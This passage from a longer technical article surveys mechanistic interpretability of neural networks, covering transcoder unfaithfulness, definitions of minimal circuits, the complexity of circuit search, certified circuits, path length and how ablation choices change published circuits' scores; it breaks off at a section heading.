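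The graphs also show only active features by default. This keeps a completely inactive backup out of the explanation, which is correct if the aim is to find the circuit in use. But a feature can matter because something keeps it inactive. Claude 3.5 Haiku has features that make it decline to answer, and features for familiar people or facts suppress them. A graph of only the active features would show the answer but not what prevented the refusal. A backup that the main route inhibits would also be missing from the graph.

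Error nodes can hide a computation entirely, because the graph doesn't show where their values come from. When Ameisen and colleagues traced the model's refusal of a malware request written in scrambled spelling, almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes. Lindsey and colleagues estimate that the method gives satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they have tried, and their published cases are drawn from these successes.

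### Does the replacement model use the same mechanism?

Ameisen and colleagues checked how well the graphs predict interventions in the original model. They calculated each feature's influence on another by combining all the paths between them. This influence had a rank correlation of 0.72 with how much ablating the first feature affected the second. It also predicted effects on the output better than direct edges alone did, which supports tracing indirect routes. But when they made the same change in both models, the cosine similarity between the models' responses was about 0.8 one layer later, and the errors compounded with each further layer.

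A transcoder can match its training data perfectly and still use a different mechanism from the model it replaces. Olah (2025), in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, gives an example using a network that computes the absolute value of each number in a list, with two neurons per number, one for positive values and one for negative values. Olah trained a transcoder on data in which one list, with 1 in the first three places and 0 elsewhere, appeared about 5% of the time. The transcoder learned a feature that detected this list and produced the whole answer at once.

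The original network has no such feature and handles the three numbers separately. The transcoder memorised the list because training rewards it for activating few features, and memorising let it use one feature instead of three. Olah removed the memorised feature by also training the transcoder to respond to small input changes the way the original network does, but he presents the results as very preliminary.

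*Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits*, on the programme of the ICML machine learning conference in 2026, describes a similar problem that affects the number of steps. Its test network takes four inputs, *a* to *d*, each either 1 or −1, and determines whether *a* differs from *b* and *c* differs from *d*. The weights were set by hand, so the true mechanism is known:

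1. Four neurons in the first layer compare the inputs within each pair. If a pair differs, one of its two neurons outputs 1.
2. One neuron in the second layer adds the four outputs and subtracts 1. It is active only if both pairs differ.

A cross-layer transcoder reproduced both layers perfectly without activating any feature in the second layer. Eight first-layer features acted as a lookup table and wrote the final answer directly from the inputs. This one-step explanation is wrong, because cutting the connection between the layers in the original network destroys the answer. A per-layer transcoder, whose features write only to their own layer, recovered both steps.

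The training penalty favours the one-step version. It depends on the combined length of a feature's output weights, which grows slowly as the feature writes to more layers. A feature that writes with strength 1 to each of four layers has a combined length of √4 = 2, while four separate features of strength 1 have a total length of 4. Once an early feature is active, having it also produce the later layers' outputs adds little to the penalty.

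There are signs of the same bias in language models. In GPT-2 small, a cross-layer transcoder often had more than three times as many active features in the first layer as in later ones, whereas per-layer transcoders had similar numbers throughout. In Gemma-2 2B, nearly all the contributions in the cross-layer graphs came from the first two layers, while all the layers contributed about equally in the per-layer graphs.

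The two methods also gave different explanations for a memorised text. Gemma-2 2B continues the phrase "publish, distribute, sublicense, and/or" from a well-known software licence with "sell". The per-layer graph contained general features for lists of present-tense verbs and more specific features for the licence. The cross-layer graph showed mostly direct links from the licence's words to "sell", which suggests pure memorisation.

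The general verb features seem to be real. They activated on 11 of 20 new prompts that contained such lists and on none of 20 control prompts, and suppressing them changed "sell" to "selling". They had a similar effect on an invented licence that the model could not have memorised. But nobody knows the true mechanism in Gemma-2 2B, and *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* acknowledges that some of the intermediate steps may be artifacts of the per-layer transcoder.

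Ameisen and colleagues had already noted the risk. Cross-layer graphs are easier to read than per-layer graphs, with an average path of 2.3 steps instead of 3.7, partly because they merge features that repeat across layers. But on a prompt about capitals, this merging hid a chain in which features for Copenhagen and Denmark activated each other. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026), which used per-layer transcoders to study Qwen-3 models, notes that cross-layer transcoders usually need fewer active features for the same accuracy but take more compute to train.

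One proposed remedy is to penalise the weights to each layer separately, so that writing to four layers incurs four times the penalty of writing to one. This may not be enough, since a commenter on the online version of the paper tried it on Qwen 3 and saw little change in how the active features were spread across layers.

This bias affects the Dallas example too, because its graph came from a cross-layer transcoder. The bias favors skipping the Texas step, so the step's appearance in the graph makes it more credible, and the swap to California also supports it. The shortcut is less certain, because it could be a real association between Dallas and Austin or part of the two-step route that the transcoder turned into a direct link. A per-layer graph of the same prompt would help distinguish these possibilities.

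### Comparing tracing with removal

The two-route example from the first section shows how tracing and removal complement each other. In model 1, routes A and B each add 3. In model 2, A adds 3, and B adds 3 only if A is ablated. We can add a model 3, in which A and B each add 3, but a later component reads A's output and subtracts 3.

| Measurement | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
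| Direct contribution of A in the intact run | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Direct contribution of B in the intact run | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Loss when A is removed | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Loss when B is removed | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Loss when both are removed | 6 | 3 | 3 |

In model 2, tracing shows that B is idle, but not that B could take over.

Direct contributions alone do not distinguish model 1 from model 3, where A has no net effect because the later component cancels its contribution. Removing A distinguishes them, but it has the same result in models 2 and 3. In model 2, B replaces the answer that A had supplied, while in model 3 the later component was already cancelling A's contribution.

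Tracing A's indirect effects could also reveal the cancellation if the calculation keeps their signs. But Ameisen and colleagues use an influence measure that either treats negative edges as positive or sets them to zero, so a feature whose effects cancel can still appear important.

Tracing also cannot distinguish an AND gate from an OR gate. Suppose two components each send 1 to a neuron that activates when its input exceeds a threshold. The neuron is an OR gate if the threshold is 0.5 and an AND gate if it is 1.5. In the intact run, the input is 2 and each component supplies half of it, so the trace is the same for both gates. Removing one component distinguishes them, because the input falls to 1, which activates the neuron only if the threshold is 0.5.

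## Choosing the most compact circuit or the shortest path

When several circuits pass the same tests, a researcher can choose the most compact one, or the one whose signal passes through the fewest components between input and output. Neither rule measures what a circuit contributes when the model runs normally, so a researcher who relies on either has to assume that models tend to use small or short mechanisms.

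### What "compact" can mean

Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, distinguish four definitions of a minimal circuit, which they illustrate with a toy network. It has two inputs, *x*₁ and *x*₂, which are each 0 or 1, and six nodes:

| Node | *v*₁ | *v*₂ | *v*₃ | *v*₄ | *v*₅ | *v*₆ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value | *x*₂ | *x*₁ | *x*₁ | *x*₁ XOR *x*₂ | *x*₁ XOR *x*₂ | 0 |

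The output is 1 if an odd number of nodes are 1. Nodes *v*₂ and *v*₃ cancel, as do *v*₄ and *v*₅, so the output always equals *x*₂. A circuit counts as faithful if it also outputs *x*₂ on every input.

| Name | Definition | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Quasi-minimal | Removing at least one of the parts breaks the circuit | all six nodes |
| Locally minimal | Removing any single part breaks it | *v*₁, *v*₂, *v*₃ |
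| Subset-minimal | Removing any part or group of parts breaks it | *v*₂, *v*₄ |
| Cardinally minimal | No faithful circuit has fewer parts | *v*₁ |

The circuit of *v*₁, *v*₂ and *v*₃ fails if any one node is removed, but it still works if *v*₂ and *v*₃ are both removed, leaving only *v*₁. The circuit of *v*₂ and *v*₄ fails if anything is removed, but it is twice as large as the circuit of *v*₁ alone.

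Niels and Iván found the same weakness in the minimality test that Wang and colleagues used for IOI. In their example, node A does the task perfectly by itself, one node always outputs +1, another always outputs −1, and the network adds the three outputs.

| Circuit | Score |
|---|---|
| {A, +1, −1} | 1 |
| {A, +1} | 0 |
| {A, −1} | 0 |
| {+1, −1} | 0 |
| {A} | 1 |

Removing any one node from {A, +1, −1} lowers the score to 0, so the circuit passes the one-part test. It is also faithful and complete. But {A} passes the same tests with a third of the nodes. A researcher would discover this only by removing +1 and −1 together.

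The result also depends on how the researcher divides the network. If +1 and −1 form a single node, the one-part test shows that this node is unnecessary. Splitting the node in two makes the same circuit minimal, although the network has not changed. The test also accepts {A, −1}, because removing −1 changes the score by a large amount, and the test counts improvements as well as declines.

Testing every group of parts is rarely possible. Hadad and colleagues identify a condition, monotonicity, under which testing one part at a time is enough. Monotonicity means that adding parts to a faithful circuit never makes it unfaithful. If a group can then be removed, each of its members can also be removed alone, because putting the others back keeps the circuit faithful.

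The example of {A} violates this condition, since adding +1 breaks the circuit. Real networks can violate it too. GPT-2 small has heads that lower the correct name's score, and *Certified Circuits* reports that accuracy in image classifiers first rose and then fell as circuits grew.

### The shortest description

Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2024), in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, call the smallest sufficient circuit the "shortest description possible in the model". But the number of parts in a circuit only roughly measures the length of its description. The three-edge IOI circuit includes all of MLP 0, which has about 4.7 million weights. A regular set of edges can also have a shorter description than a smaller irregular set. For example, "All edges from MLP 0 to the values of the heads in layer 5" describes 12 edges in one phrase, while ten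 scattered edges must be listed individually.

A fuller measure, the minimum description length, adds the number of bits needed to specify the circuit to the number needed to list the cases it gets wrong. The table gives this sum for three IOI circuits that Chen and colleagues found among GPT-2 small's 32,491 edges. The bits for specifying a circuit cover only the names of its edges, not what its components compute. The calculation also assumes that each circuit's accuracy stays the same on more sentences.

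| Circuit | Accuracy | Bits to name the edges | Total for 1,000 sentences | Total for 100,000 sentences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 edges | 86.7% | 42 | about 600 | about 56,600 |
| 11 edges | 90% (reported as over 90%) | 140 | about 600 | about 47,000 |
| 1,158 edges | 100% | 7,200 | 7,200 | 7,200 |

On 1,000 sentences, the two small circuits have descriptions of about the same length, and the large circuit's description is far longer. On 100,000 sentences, the large circuit has by far the shortest description. The choice of circuit therefore depends on how much behaviour it has to explain. A researcher who looks for the fewest edges makes the same choice less explicitly by setting an accuracy threshold.

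### How benchmarks reward small circuits

The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (MIB), published in 2025, compares circuits at a range of sizes. A search method scores well if its circuits are faithful even when small. According to Chen and colleagues, this scoring relies on the assumption that further compression leads towards a single essential core.

This criticism is only partly fair. Rewarding small circuits is a reasonable way to compare search methods, because otherwise a method could score well by keeping most of the model. It becomes a problem if researchers assume the highest-scoring circuit is the one the model uses, since a backup circuit that the model isn't using can score just as well.

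*Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (2024) lists three properties of an ideal circuit: it matches the model's performance, removing it eliminates the ability, and it has no redundant edges (minimality). The last two conflict in a model with OR gates, because a circuit must include every edge of a gate for its removal to eliminate the ability, but needs only one to match the model's performance.

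### Why the smallest circuit is hard to find

Adolfi and colleagues studied how the computation needed to find circuits grows with network size. They proved their results for multilayer perceptrons, treating each neuron as a separate part.

For a single input, a proposed circuit is easy to check by running it, but finding a sufficient circuit below a given size is NP-complete, so no known method solves every case in time polynomial in the size of the network. If the circuit has to work on every possible input, the problem belongs to a class that researchers believe is harder still, because even checking one candidate may require running it on an enormous number of inputs.

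Finding the smallest circuit is generally still hard when the network is shallow. Finding one close to the smallest is also hard, under the standard forms of approximation that Adolfi and colleagues considered.

They proved similar results for questions about redundancy. In general, it is intractable to count the sufficient circuits for an input, or to find a small set of neurons that intersects every sufficient circuit. Such a set would be the ideal target for disabling a behaviour despite backups. Checking whether a behaviour survives every ablation of up to *k* neurons is also hard, but becomes manageable if the researcher restricts the test to a small set of suspect neurons.

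A quasi-minimal circuit is much easier to find. A binary search works as follows:

1. Put the parts in some order. The full network gives the right answer and the empty one does not.
2. Remove half of the parts. If the answer is still right, remove half of those that remain. Otherwise, restore half of those just removed.
3. Continue until two circuits differ by one part, and only the larger one gives the right answer.

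This takes about 15 tests for 32,491 edges. It guarantees that one part of the final circuit is essential, but any number of the others may be useless. Adolfi and colleagues argue that ACDC, which also runs in polynomial time, is well suited to finding such quasi-minimal circuits and unlikely to solve the harder problems. This would help explain why ACDC's circuits contain unnecessary parts and vary with its settings.

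These are worst-case results, so they do not show that finding the smallest circuit in GPT-2 small is infeasible. Training may give networks a structure that makes the search easier, and solvers often handle large NP-complete problems well. But a circuit reported as "minimal" is usually just the smallest one the search found. Chen and colleagues found their three-edge circuit by testing every combination, which was possible only because they had already narrowed the candidates to 11 edges.

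### What the certified methods guarantee

Two papers from February 2026 give mathematical guarantees about circuits. Hadad and colleagues prove that a circuit's output stays within a set distance of the network's output for every input in a continuous region, such as all slightly altered versions of an image. They join a copy of the circuit to the full network, give both the same input, and use a verification program to prove a bound on the difference between their outputs. They can also prove that the circuit stays faithful when the parts of the network outside it take any values within a range.

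Their networks were small image classifiers for handwritten digits (MNIST), photographs (CIFAR-10), traffic signs (GTSRB) and aircraft taxiing (TaxiNet). They compared the certified circuits with ones found by testing sampled inputs. They measured circuit size in neurons for MNIST and in convolutional filters for the others.

| Dataset | Average size, sampled | Sampled circuits that were robust | Average size, certified | Average time to certify |
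|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 16.5 | 46.5% | 19.2 | 50 minutes |
| MNIST | 12.6 | 19.2% | 15.8 | 10 minutes |
| GTSRB | 28.9 | 27.6% | 29.6 | 17 minutes |
| TaxiNet | 5.8 | 9.5% | 6.8 | 3 minutes |

All the certified circuits were robust. The sampled circuits were smaller on average in every case, but most of them stopped matching the network somewhere in the region. They looked more compact partly because their test was too easy.

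Hadad and colleagues find the smallest circuit using blocking sets, which are groups of parts whose removal leaves no faithful circuit. Suppose a network can do a task with A alone or with B and C together. Then {A, B} and {A, C} are blocking sets, and every faithful circuit must contain at least one member of each. {A} is the smallest set that does this, so it is the smallest circuit. The method needs monotonicity. Under certain conditions, they can guarantee it by requiring robustness to changes both in the input and outside the circuit.

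Their experiments covered only blocking sets of up to three parts. These sets give a lower limit on the size of any faithful circuit. In some runs, the circuit they had found by removing parts one at a time matched that limit, so no smaller faithful circuit existed. However, the smallest circuit may not be unique. If A and B can each do the task alone, the only minimal blocking set is {A, B}, and {A} and {B} are equally small circuits. Proving that a circuit is as small as possible would therefore not show which one the network uses.

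*Certified Circuits* guarantees something different: that small changes to the set of examples would not change which parts the method selects. It deletes each example with probability *p*, runs an ordinary search on what remains, and repeats this 1,000 times. A part enters the circuit if its estimated probability of selection is reliably above a threshold *τ*. With 99.9% confidence, the selection then stays the same for up to

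*r* = log(1.5 − *τ*) / log *p*, rounded down,

added, deleted or replaced examples. The usual settings for images, *p* = 0.6 and *τ* = 0.95, give 1.17, so the guarantee covers one change. Larger datasets allowed guarantees for up to 59.

This method runs on larger models, including GPT-2 small and the image classifiers ResNet and ViT. On three language tasks, its circuits reached 100% accuracy with 38–75% fewer edges than those from EAP-IG. They were stable but not the smallest. The certified IOI circuit contained 12.9% of the edges, while Chen and colleagues found a fully accurate one with 3.6%, although the two studies may have ablated the other edges differently.

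A small and accurate circuit can still be a poor account of the model. On ImageNet-A, a set of difficult photographs, the full ResNet-101 classified 7% correctly and the certified circuits 94%. Whatever caused the improvement, the circuits were not reproducing what the full model did. The study tested each circuit only on images of its own class, so a circuit that labeled every image "crocodile" would score perfectly on crocodiles.

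### Does the model use the smallest circuit?

One argument for choosing the smallest circuit is that the search has fewer candidates, so it is less likely to find one that performs well by chance. There are about 2⁴² ways to choose three edges from GPT-2 small. If each circuit's answers on 1,000 sentences were random, the chance that any of them would reach 86.7% accuracy would be about 1 in 2³⁹⁰. The success of the three-edge circuit is therefore not luck. The earlier calculation could not rule out luck for a circuit with 1,158 edges.

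This makes it likely that a small circuit reflects something real in the weights, but it does not show that the model uses that ability in the same way. The three-edge circuit, for example, may work only because of the ablation.

Another argument is that training removes mechanisms the model doesn't need. The clearest example is in *MINAR* (He, Jenne and colleagues, 2026), which studied a graph neural network, a model that processes networks of connected points instead of text. The model learned to compute the shortest distance from one point to the others with the Bellman–Ford algorithm, which repeatedly updates each point's distance using its neighbours' distances.

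Their method found a circuit made up of 10 of the network's 18,240 weights. By itself, this circuit had an error of 0.0545, compared with 0.0578 for the full network. Removing it raised the error to about 21,871. This network did use the smallest circuit, since the rest of the network could not do the task.

The full network already worked well on new graphs after about 1,000 rounds of training, but the 10 weights did not work alone until about round 3,000. In between, the network relied on a larger circuit, which training gradually reduced. The extra weights were a necessary part of the working mechanism during that period. He and colleagues contrast them with the "vestigial circuits" in other work, which memorise examples or follow poor rules and later disappear. Choosing the 10 weights during that period because they were the smallest eventual solution would have identified the wrong circuit.

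When a network was also trained to determine which points can be reached at all, it reused the distance it had already computed and checked whether it was too large. A circuit of only 11 edges therefore covered both tasks. Reuse like this would make small circuits a good guide to the ones the model uses.

However, He and colleagues used L1 regularisation to make their networks sparse. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* also obtained simpler circuits by training transformers with most weights constrained to be zero. Ordinary language models have no such constraint. In the small Boolean networks described earlier, even L1 regularisation was only weakly related to whether a network had a single circuit.

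Most language models train with weight decay, which acts much like a penalty on squared weights. Its effect on redundancy depends on the routes. Suppose a signal of strength 1 can pass through one route or divide equally between two identical ones, and each route multiplies the signal by the same number of weights. The lowest possible penalties are:

| Weights in each route | One route carries everything | Two routes carry half each |
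|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 3 | 3.8 |

With a single weight per route, splitting the work evenly between two routes lowers the weight-decay penalty from 1 to 0.5, because 0.5² + 0.5² = 0.5. With two weights per route, the penalty is the same either way, and with three, it is lower for one route. Real components are far more complicated, but the example shows that weight decay doesn't always favour small circuits. Training may also keep a second route that slightly improves predictions, if the improvement outweighs the penalty.

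A small circuit can be misleading even in a model built to be sparse. *Weight-sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful* (2026) reports that pruning such a model achieved low error even on a nonsense task. The pruned model could lack important attention patterns, and its nodes could play different roles than in the original.

The rule also fails when circuits tie, as some of the perfect XOR circuits did, and when the unused route is smaller. In the earlier example where route B contributes only if route A is ablated, a search for the smallest faithful circuit would return B if B had fewer edges than A. If both routes normally contribute, the search would return one and omit the other.

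To test the rule, researchers would need to measure what each circuit contributes in the unmodified run, across many pairs of redundant circuits. If the smaller circuit usually contributed more, size would be useful evidence of which one the model uses. None of the studies described here has made that comparison. Until someone does, compactness is a weak reason to prefer one working circuit over another, though it is still a good reason to remove unnecessary components from a circuit.

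### Is the shortest path the one in use?

Path length is the number of components a signal passes through between the input and the output. It differs from size, because a circuit with a hundred edges can consist entirely of short parallel paths, while a circuit with only eight edges can be one long chain. Preferring the shortest path remains an intuition, since no paper appears to propose path length as a rule for choosing between circuits in language models.

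The intuition has some basis in the residual stream, which lets a signal skip any component. In a residual network with 12 blocks, a signal can pass through or skip each one, which gives 2¹² = 4,096 paths. The most common path length is 6 blocks, with 924 paths. But if each block passes on only 0.3 of the signal, a path through *k* blocks has strength 0.3ᵏ, and the total strength of all paths of that length is their number times 0.3ᵏ.

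| Path length | Number of paths | Strength of each path | Share of the total signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 4% |
| 1 | 12 | 0.3 | 15% |
| 2 | 66 | 0.09 | 25% |
| 3 | 220 | 0.027 | 25% |
| 4 | 495 | 0.0081 | 17% |
| 5 | 792 | 0.0024 | 8% |
| 6 | 924 | 0.0007 | 3% |

The shortest path is the strongest single path, but it carries only 4% of the total. Paths of length 2 and 3 together carry about half, so fairly short paths dominate as a group.

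The result depends heavily on the assumed 0.3. If each block passed on 0.8 of the signal, paths of length 5 would carry the largest share. The calculation also assumes that all paths reinforce each other, but some heads and layers in language models counteract earlier ones. And it treats the blocks as linear, but a non-linear block responds to the sum of its inputs, so its output doesn't divide neatly into one contribution per path.

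*Residual Networks Behave Like Ensembles of Relatively Shallow Networks* (Veit, Wilber and Belongie, 2016) found a similar pattern in image classifiers. In a network with 110 layers, most of the gradient during training came from paths only 10 to 34 layers deep, although the typical path was much longer. Removing a single block from a trained residual network usually did little damage. These results show which paths carry most of the gradient during training, but not which of two particular circuits produces an answer.

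In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (2021), Elhage, Nanda and colleagues made a more direct measurement in a transformer with two layers of attention heads and no MLPs. The path that skips all the heads reduced the prediction error by 1.8 nats (a unit of information) compared with guessing uniformly. Paths through one head reduced it by another 5.2 nats, and paths through two heads by only another 0.3.

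This favours short paths, though not the shortest one. But the measurement held attention patterns fixed, so it left out the paths that determine where a head attends. In an induction head, the copied word may pass through only one head, but that head's attention to the word depends on another head in the layer below. The longer path through both heads is essential, even though the measurement counts only the path through one.

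The IOI circuit has the same structure. A name mover can copy "Mary" almost directly from the input, but it attends to "Mary" because of a signal that passes through at least two earlier heads. The circuit's length therefore depends on whether we count the path of the copied information or the path that controls attention. If we measure each circuit by its longest path, the three-edge circuit is shorter because its signal passes through only MLP 0 and one head. Choosing it for its length would leave out the path that normally controls where the name movers attend.

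The Dallas example is another reason to be cautious about choosing the shortest path. The direct link from Dallas to Austin is shorter than the route through Texas, but changing the Texas features changed the answer. The measured length of a path also depends on the tool, because cross-layer transcoders can turn several steps into one.

Weight decay doesn't consistently favour short paths either. For a signal of strength 1, the lowest possible penalty is 1 for a path with one weight, 2 with two and 3 with three. For a signal of strength 10, the penalties are 100, 20 and about 14, so the longest path has the lowest penalty.

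Better evidence would come from models that have two working routes of different lengths for the same task. Researchers would measure how much each route contributes in the unmodified run, including its effect on attention, and repeat this across many tasks and models. If the shorter route usually contributed more, path length could help them decide which candidates to examine first. They would still need to measure each particular circuit, because some tasks need several steps.

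## Tests on circuits whose structure is known, and on published circuits

Researchers can check whether a search method, or a rule such as compactness, chooses the right circuit by testing it on a model they have built around a circuit they designed. They can't check this in an ordinary language model because nobody knows the right circuit in advance.

### Models with a planted circuit

Tracr, a tool from 2023, turns a short program into the weights of a small transformer. One standard program reverses a list, and another computes the fraction of symbols so far that are x. Because Tracr sets where each step happens, researchers know which edges the model uses to run the program.

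Bhaskar and colleagues ran Edge Pruning on both models and recovered exactly the right edges. The list-reversal model needed careful tuning and 6,000 training steps, compared with 720 for the other. When the right circuit is unknown, it is harder to tell whether the settings are good.

The same method gave less consistent results on GPT-2 small. Twelve runs from different random starting points produced circuits of almost the same size and faithfulness, but pairs of IOI circuits overlapped by only 52–64%. For the task of choosing "he" or "she", the overlap was 42–50%. A method that finds the right circuit in a model with only one therefore won't necessarily find a unique circuit in a model that may have several.

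Bhaskar and colleagues also removed each edge of a circuit from the full model and, separately, from the isolated circuit. Every edge that mattered in the model also mattered in the circuit, but some mattered only in the circuit. They suggest the search may have missed backups, which would make the circuit more sensitive to damage than the model.

Tracr models are unlike trained ones, since most of their weights and activations are zero. Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024), in *InterpBench*, therefore trained 86 small transformers by gradient descent to carry out known circuits. The circuits of 85 come from Tracr programs, and the last is a simplified IOI circuit. Training penalises a model in three cases:

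1. It gives the wrong answer in an unmodified run.
2. A component assigned to a step of the program receives its value from another input, and the answer differs from what the program gives after the same swap.
3. A component outside the circuit receives its value from another input, and the answer changes.

Earlier work used only the first two penalties. Models trained that way passed the tests for the planted circuit, but components outside it still affected the answer.

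Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues tested five search methods on 16 of the models, measuring how well each ranked the true edges above the others. ACDC and EAP-IG did best, with no significant difference between them. A mask learned over edges came third, and ordinary EAP did poorly.

This ranking may not apply to ordinary models. Gradients in the trained models were very small, possibly because training continued until every swap in the validation data gave the expected answer. EAP and learned masks both rely on gradients, so this puts them at a disadvantage. The benchmark paper calls the benchmark a worst-case test, arguing that a method that fails on such simple models will also fail on large ones. But a method that failed because of unusually small gradients might still work on large models.

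### A test with one circuit in use and one idle

A model with one planted circuit cannot show whether a method chooses correctly between two. Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues acknowledge that each of their models has only one, and suggest planting many. At least two of those circuits would have to do the same task, because otherwise the method would not have to choose between them. The two-rule control in the copying study does not test this choice either, because its rules give different answers.

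The training method also discourages backups, because the second penalty would apply if a backup restored the original answer after a swap in the planted circuit.

A suitable test needs a model with two circuits for one task, where A is in use and B is idle. A small example shows how this could work. Let *x* be 1 on the clean input and 0 on the corrupted one. The logit difference starts at −2, A adds 3*x*, and B adds

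max(0, 3*x* − 2*a*),

where *a* is the value that B reads from A. In the intact run, A adds 3 and B adds max(0, 3 − 6) = 0, so the logit difference is 1. If a researcher removes A entirely, *a* becomes 0 and B adds 3 instead. This behaves like model 2 in the two-route example from the first section.

For this network, one can work out what each type of search would return:

| Search | Circuit returned | Reason |
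|---|---|---|
| Removing whole components one at a time | A or B, depending on the order | The logit difference stays at 1 whichever is removed first |
| ACDC | A | Cutting A's edge to the output leaves its edge to B in place, so B stays idle |
| EAP and EAP-IG | A | B's output is 0 on both the clean and the corrupted input |
| Mask trained to match the full model | A or B | Either one alone gives a logit difference of 1 |
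| Mask trained only for the right answer | A, B or both | Cutting the edge from A to B makes both contribute and raises the logit difference to 4 |

The ACDC result shows that the earlier example, in which ACDC returned an idle backup, was wrong. A search can return the backup only if it removes A as a whole, but ACDC cuts one edge at a time.

These predictions cover only one simple kind of backup. A proper test would plant such pairs in trained models, and the person running the search would not know which circuit each model uses. The idle circuit should be smaller or have a shorter path in some models, and the active one should in others, so that a rule that always picks the smaller or shorter circuit can't succeed by luck. The test should also include models in which both circuits contribute and the search should return both.

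### Three tests on six circuits

Researchers have also tested published circuits more strictly. In 2024, *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* turned its three properties of an ideal circuit into statistical tests:

- **Preserved behaviour:** the circuit should do better than the full model on about half of the inputs, within 10 percentage points.
- **Localisation:** once the circuit is removed, the scores of what remains should be statistically independent of the full model's scores.
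- **Minimality:** removing any edge should usually change the circuit's score more than removing an edge from a random path added to the circuit.

The study applied the tests to two Tracr circuits and four circuits from trained models. Among those four, the induction circuit continues a repeated phrase, the docstring circuit names the next variable in a description of Python code, and the greater-than circuit picks a year later than the one in the prompt.

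| Circuit | Edges | Inputs on which the circuit beats the model | Preserved behaviour | Localised | Minimal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tracr, share of x | 5 | Same performance by design | yes | yes | yes |
| Tracr, reversal | 11 | Same performance by design | yes | yes | yes |
| Induction | 6 | 3% | no | yes | yes |
| Docstring | 24 | 10% | no | no | unclear |
| Greater-than | 235 | 7% | no | no | no |
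| IOI | 963 | 24% | no | no | no |

It is unclear whether the docstring circuit passed the minimality test. The main text reports that it did, but the appendix says that only the induction and Tracr circuits passed.

The test for preserved behaviour is very strict because it counts how often the circuit does worse, not by how much. A circuit that was worse by 0.01 logits on every input would fail.

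Localisation is the most relevant test for redundancy. After the IOI circuit was removed, the remaining model's scores still depended on the full model's, as one would expect if backups remained. The test cannot show whether the remaining parts were contributing before the removal. A pass is also weak evidence, because a statistical test can miss a real dependence. The study did not measure how often this happens, and its induction data contained only 40 text sequences.

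The researchers could remove about 20% of the edges in the IOI circuit and about half of those in the greater-than circuit with little effect on faithfulness. Some of these edges may do nothing, but others may belong to OR gates.

In easier tests, the IOI and greater-than circuits were more faithful than random circuits containing up to 90% of the model's edges, so their performance is not due to chance.

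The damage from removing a circuit is hard to interpret. For IOI and greater-than, for example, replacing the signals in the whole model with corrupted ones changed the score less than replacing only those in the circuit. Replacing the signals with zeros did not have this effect. A likely reason is that a fully corrupted model has no information about the right answer, whereas a partly corrupted one can score a wrong answer above the right one.

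### How the kind of ablation changes the score

A published circuit's score can change greatly with the test. Wang and colleagues reported that their IOI circuit kept 87% of the model's logit difference, but they ablated whole heads, which left in place some connections that they had not proposed as part of the mechanism. When other researchers instead ablated all the edges outside the circuit, the figure rose to nearly 150%, which means the proposed circuit gives the correct name a larger logit advantage than the full model does.

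The same researchers retested two other circuits. The docstring circuit had been right on 58% of prompts, compared with 56% for the full model. Its score dropped sharply when they kept its edges only at the specified word positions, and rose sharply when they used averages instead of values from other prompts. A circuit in Pythia-2.8B that recalls which sport an athlete plays worked with averages, but its accuracy fell to zero with values from other prompts, because those values push the model towards another athlete's sport.

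An average over prompts can also hide failures on individual inputs. The IOI circuit's logit difference was close to the full model's on only a few prompts, and on some it was more than 100 times as large. The circuit also scored consistently higher on one order of the names than on the other.

The most extreme percentages are less alarming than they look. Suppose the model's logit differences on two prompts are 4 and 0.1, and the circuit's are 3 and 1. The circuit keeps 98% of the model's total logit difference, but its individual percentages are 75% and 1,000%, which average 538%. The 1,000% figure is so high mainly because the model had almost no preference on that prompt.

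The researchers who ran these tests conclude that the correct circuit for a set of prompts is undefined until someone chooses the ablation method. With zero ablation, the circuit also has to supply the information that the next word should be a name. Replacing activations with their averages over similar sentences preserves that information. The two methods therefore define different tasks, which can have different circuits.

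This problem occurs even when the mechanism is fully known. Conmy and colleagues used zero ablation to define the correct circuits in two Tracr models, but the three search methods they tested replaced activations with values from other inputs, which preserves whatever all the inputs have in common. Two of the methods also removed nodes, although the target was a set of edges. All three did fairly poorly. When other researchers used the same ablation for the target and the search, and removed edges throughout, all three methods recovered the circuits perfectly.

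The argument is right about sufficiency, because whether a circuit can do a task depends on what the rest of the model still supplies. But there can still be a fact about which circuit the model uses. When the small network above runs without ablation, A adds 3 and B adds 0, regardless of what a researcher ablates later.

A contribution has to be measured against something. A head that adds 2 to the score for "Mary" in every sentence contributes 2 compared with zero, but nothing compared with its own average. Once the researcher has stated the comparison, the contribution has a definite size.

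### Models trained to have small circuits

Another approach is to train a model so that its circuits are easy to isolate. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, OpenAI researchers trained transformers on Python code and, after each training step, set all but the largest weights to zero. The sparsest models kept about one weight in 1,000.

They tested the models on 20 tasks, each a choice between two ways to continue some code. For each task they learned a mask over single neurons and other small units, and replaced each removed unit's value with its average over the training text. They sought the smallest circuit with a loss of at most 0.15, which corresponds to a probability of about 86% for the right answer. These circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models that predicted text equally well. Size here is the number of edges, and each edge is a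 single non-zero weight, so these sizes are not comparable with the edge counts for GPT-2 small.

The circuit that closes a string with the right kind of quotation mark has 12 nodes and 9 edges. One neuron in the first MLP detects an opening quotation mark, and another indicates whether it is single or double. An attention head uses the first signal to find the mark and copies the second to the end of the string, where the model outputs the matching mark.

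The researchers tested the circuits for sufficiency and necessity. The model did the tasks much worse without the circuits, which is good evidence against a complete backup elsewhere.

The sufficiency test was more lenient. It used averages as replacement values, and in early experiments the circuits performed much worse with values drawn at random from the training text. The researchers also rescaled and shifted each circuit's final logits to improve its loss, and say they are unsure whether this is justified in general.

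### Redundancy in the bracket-counting circuit

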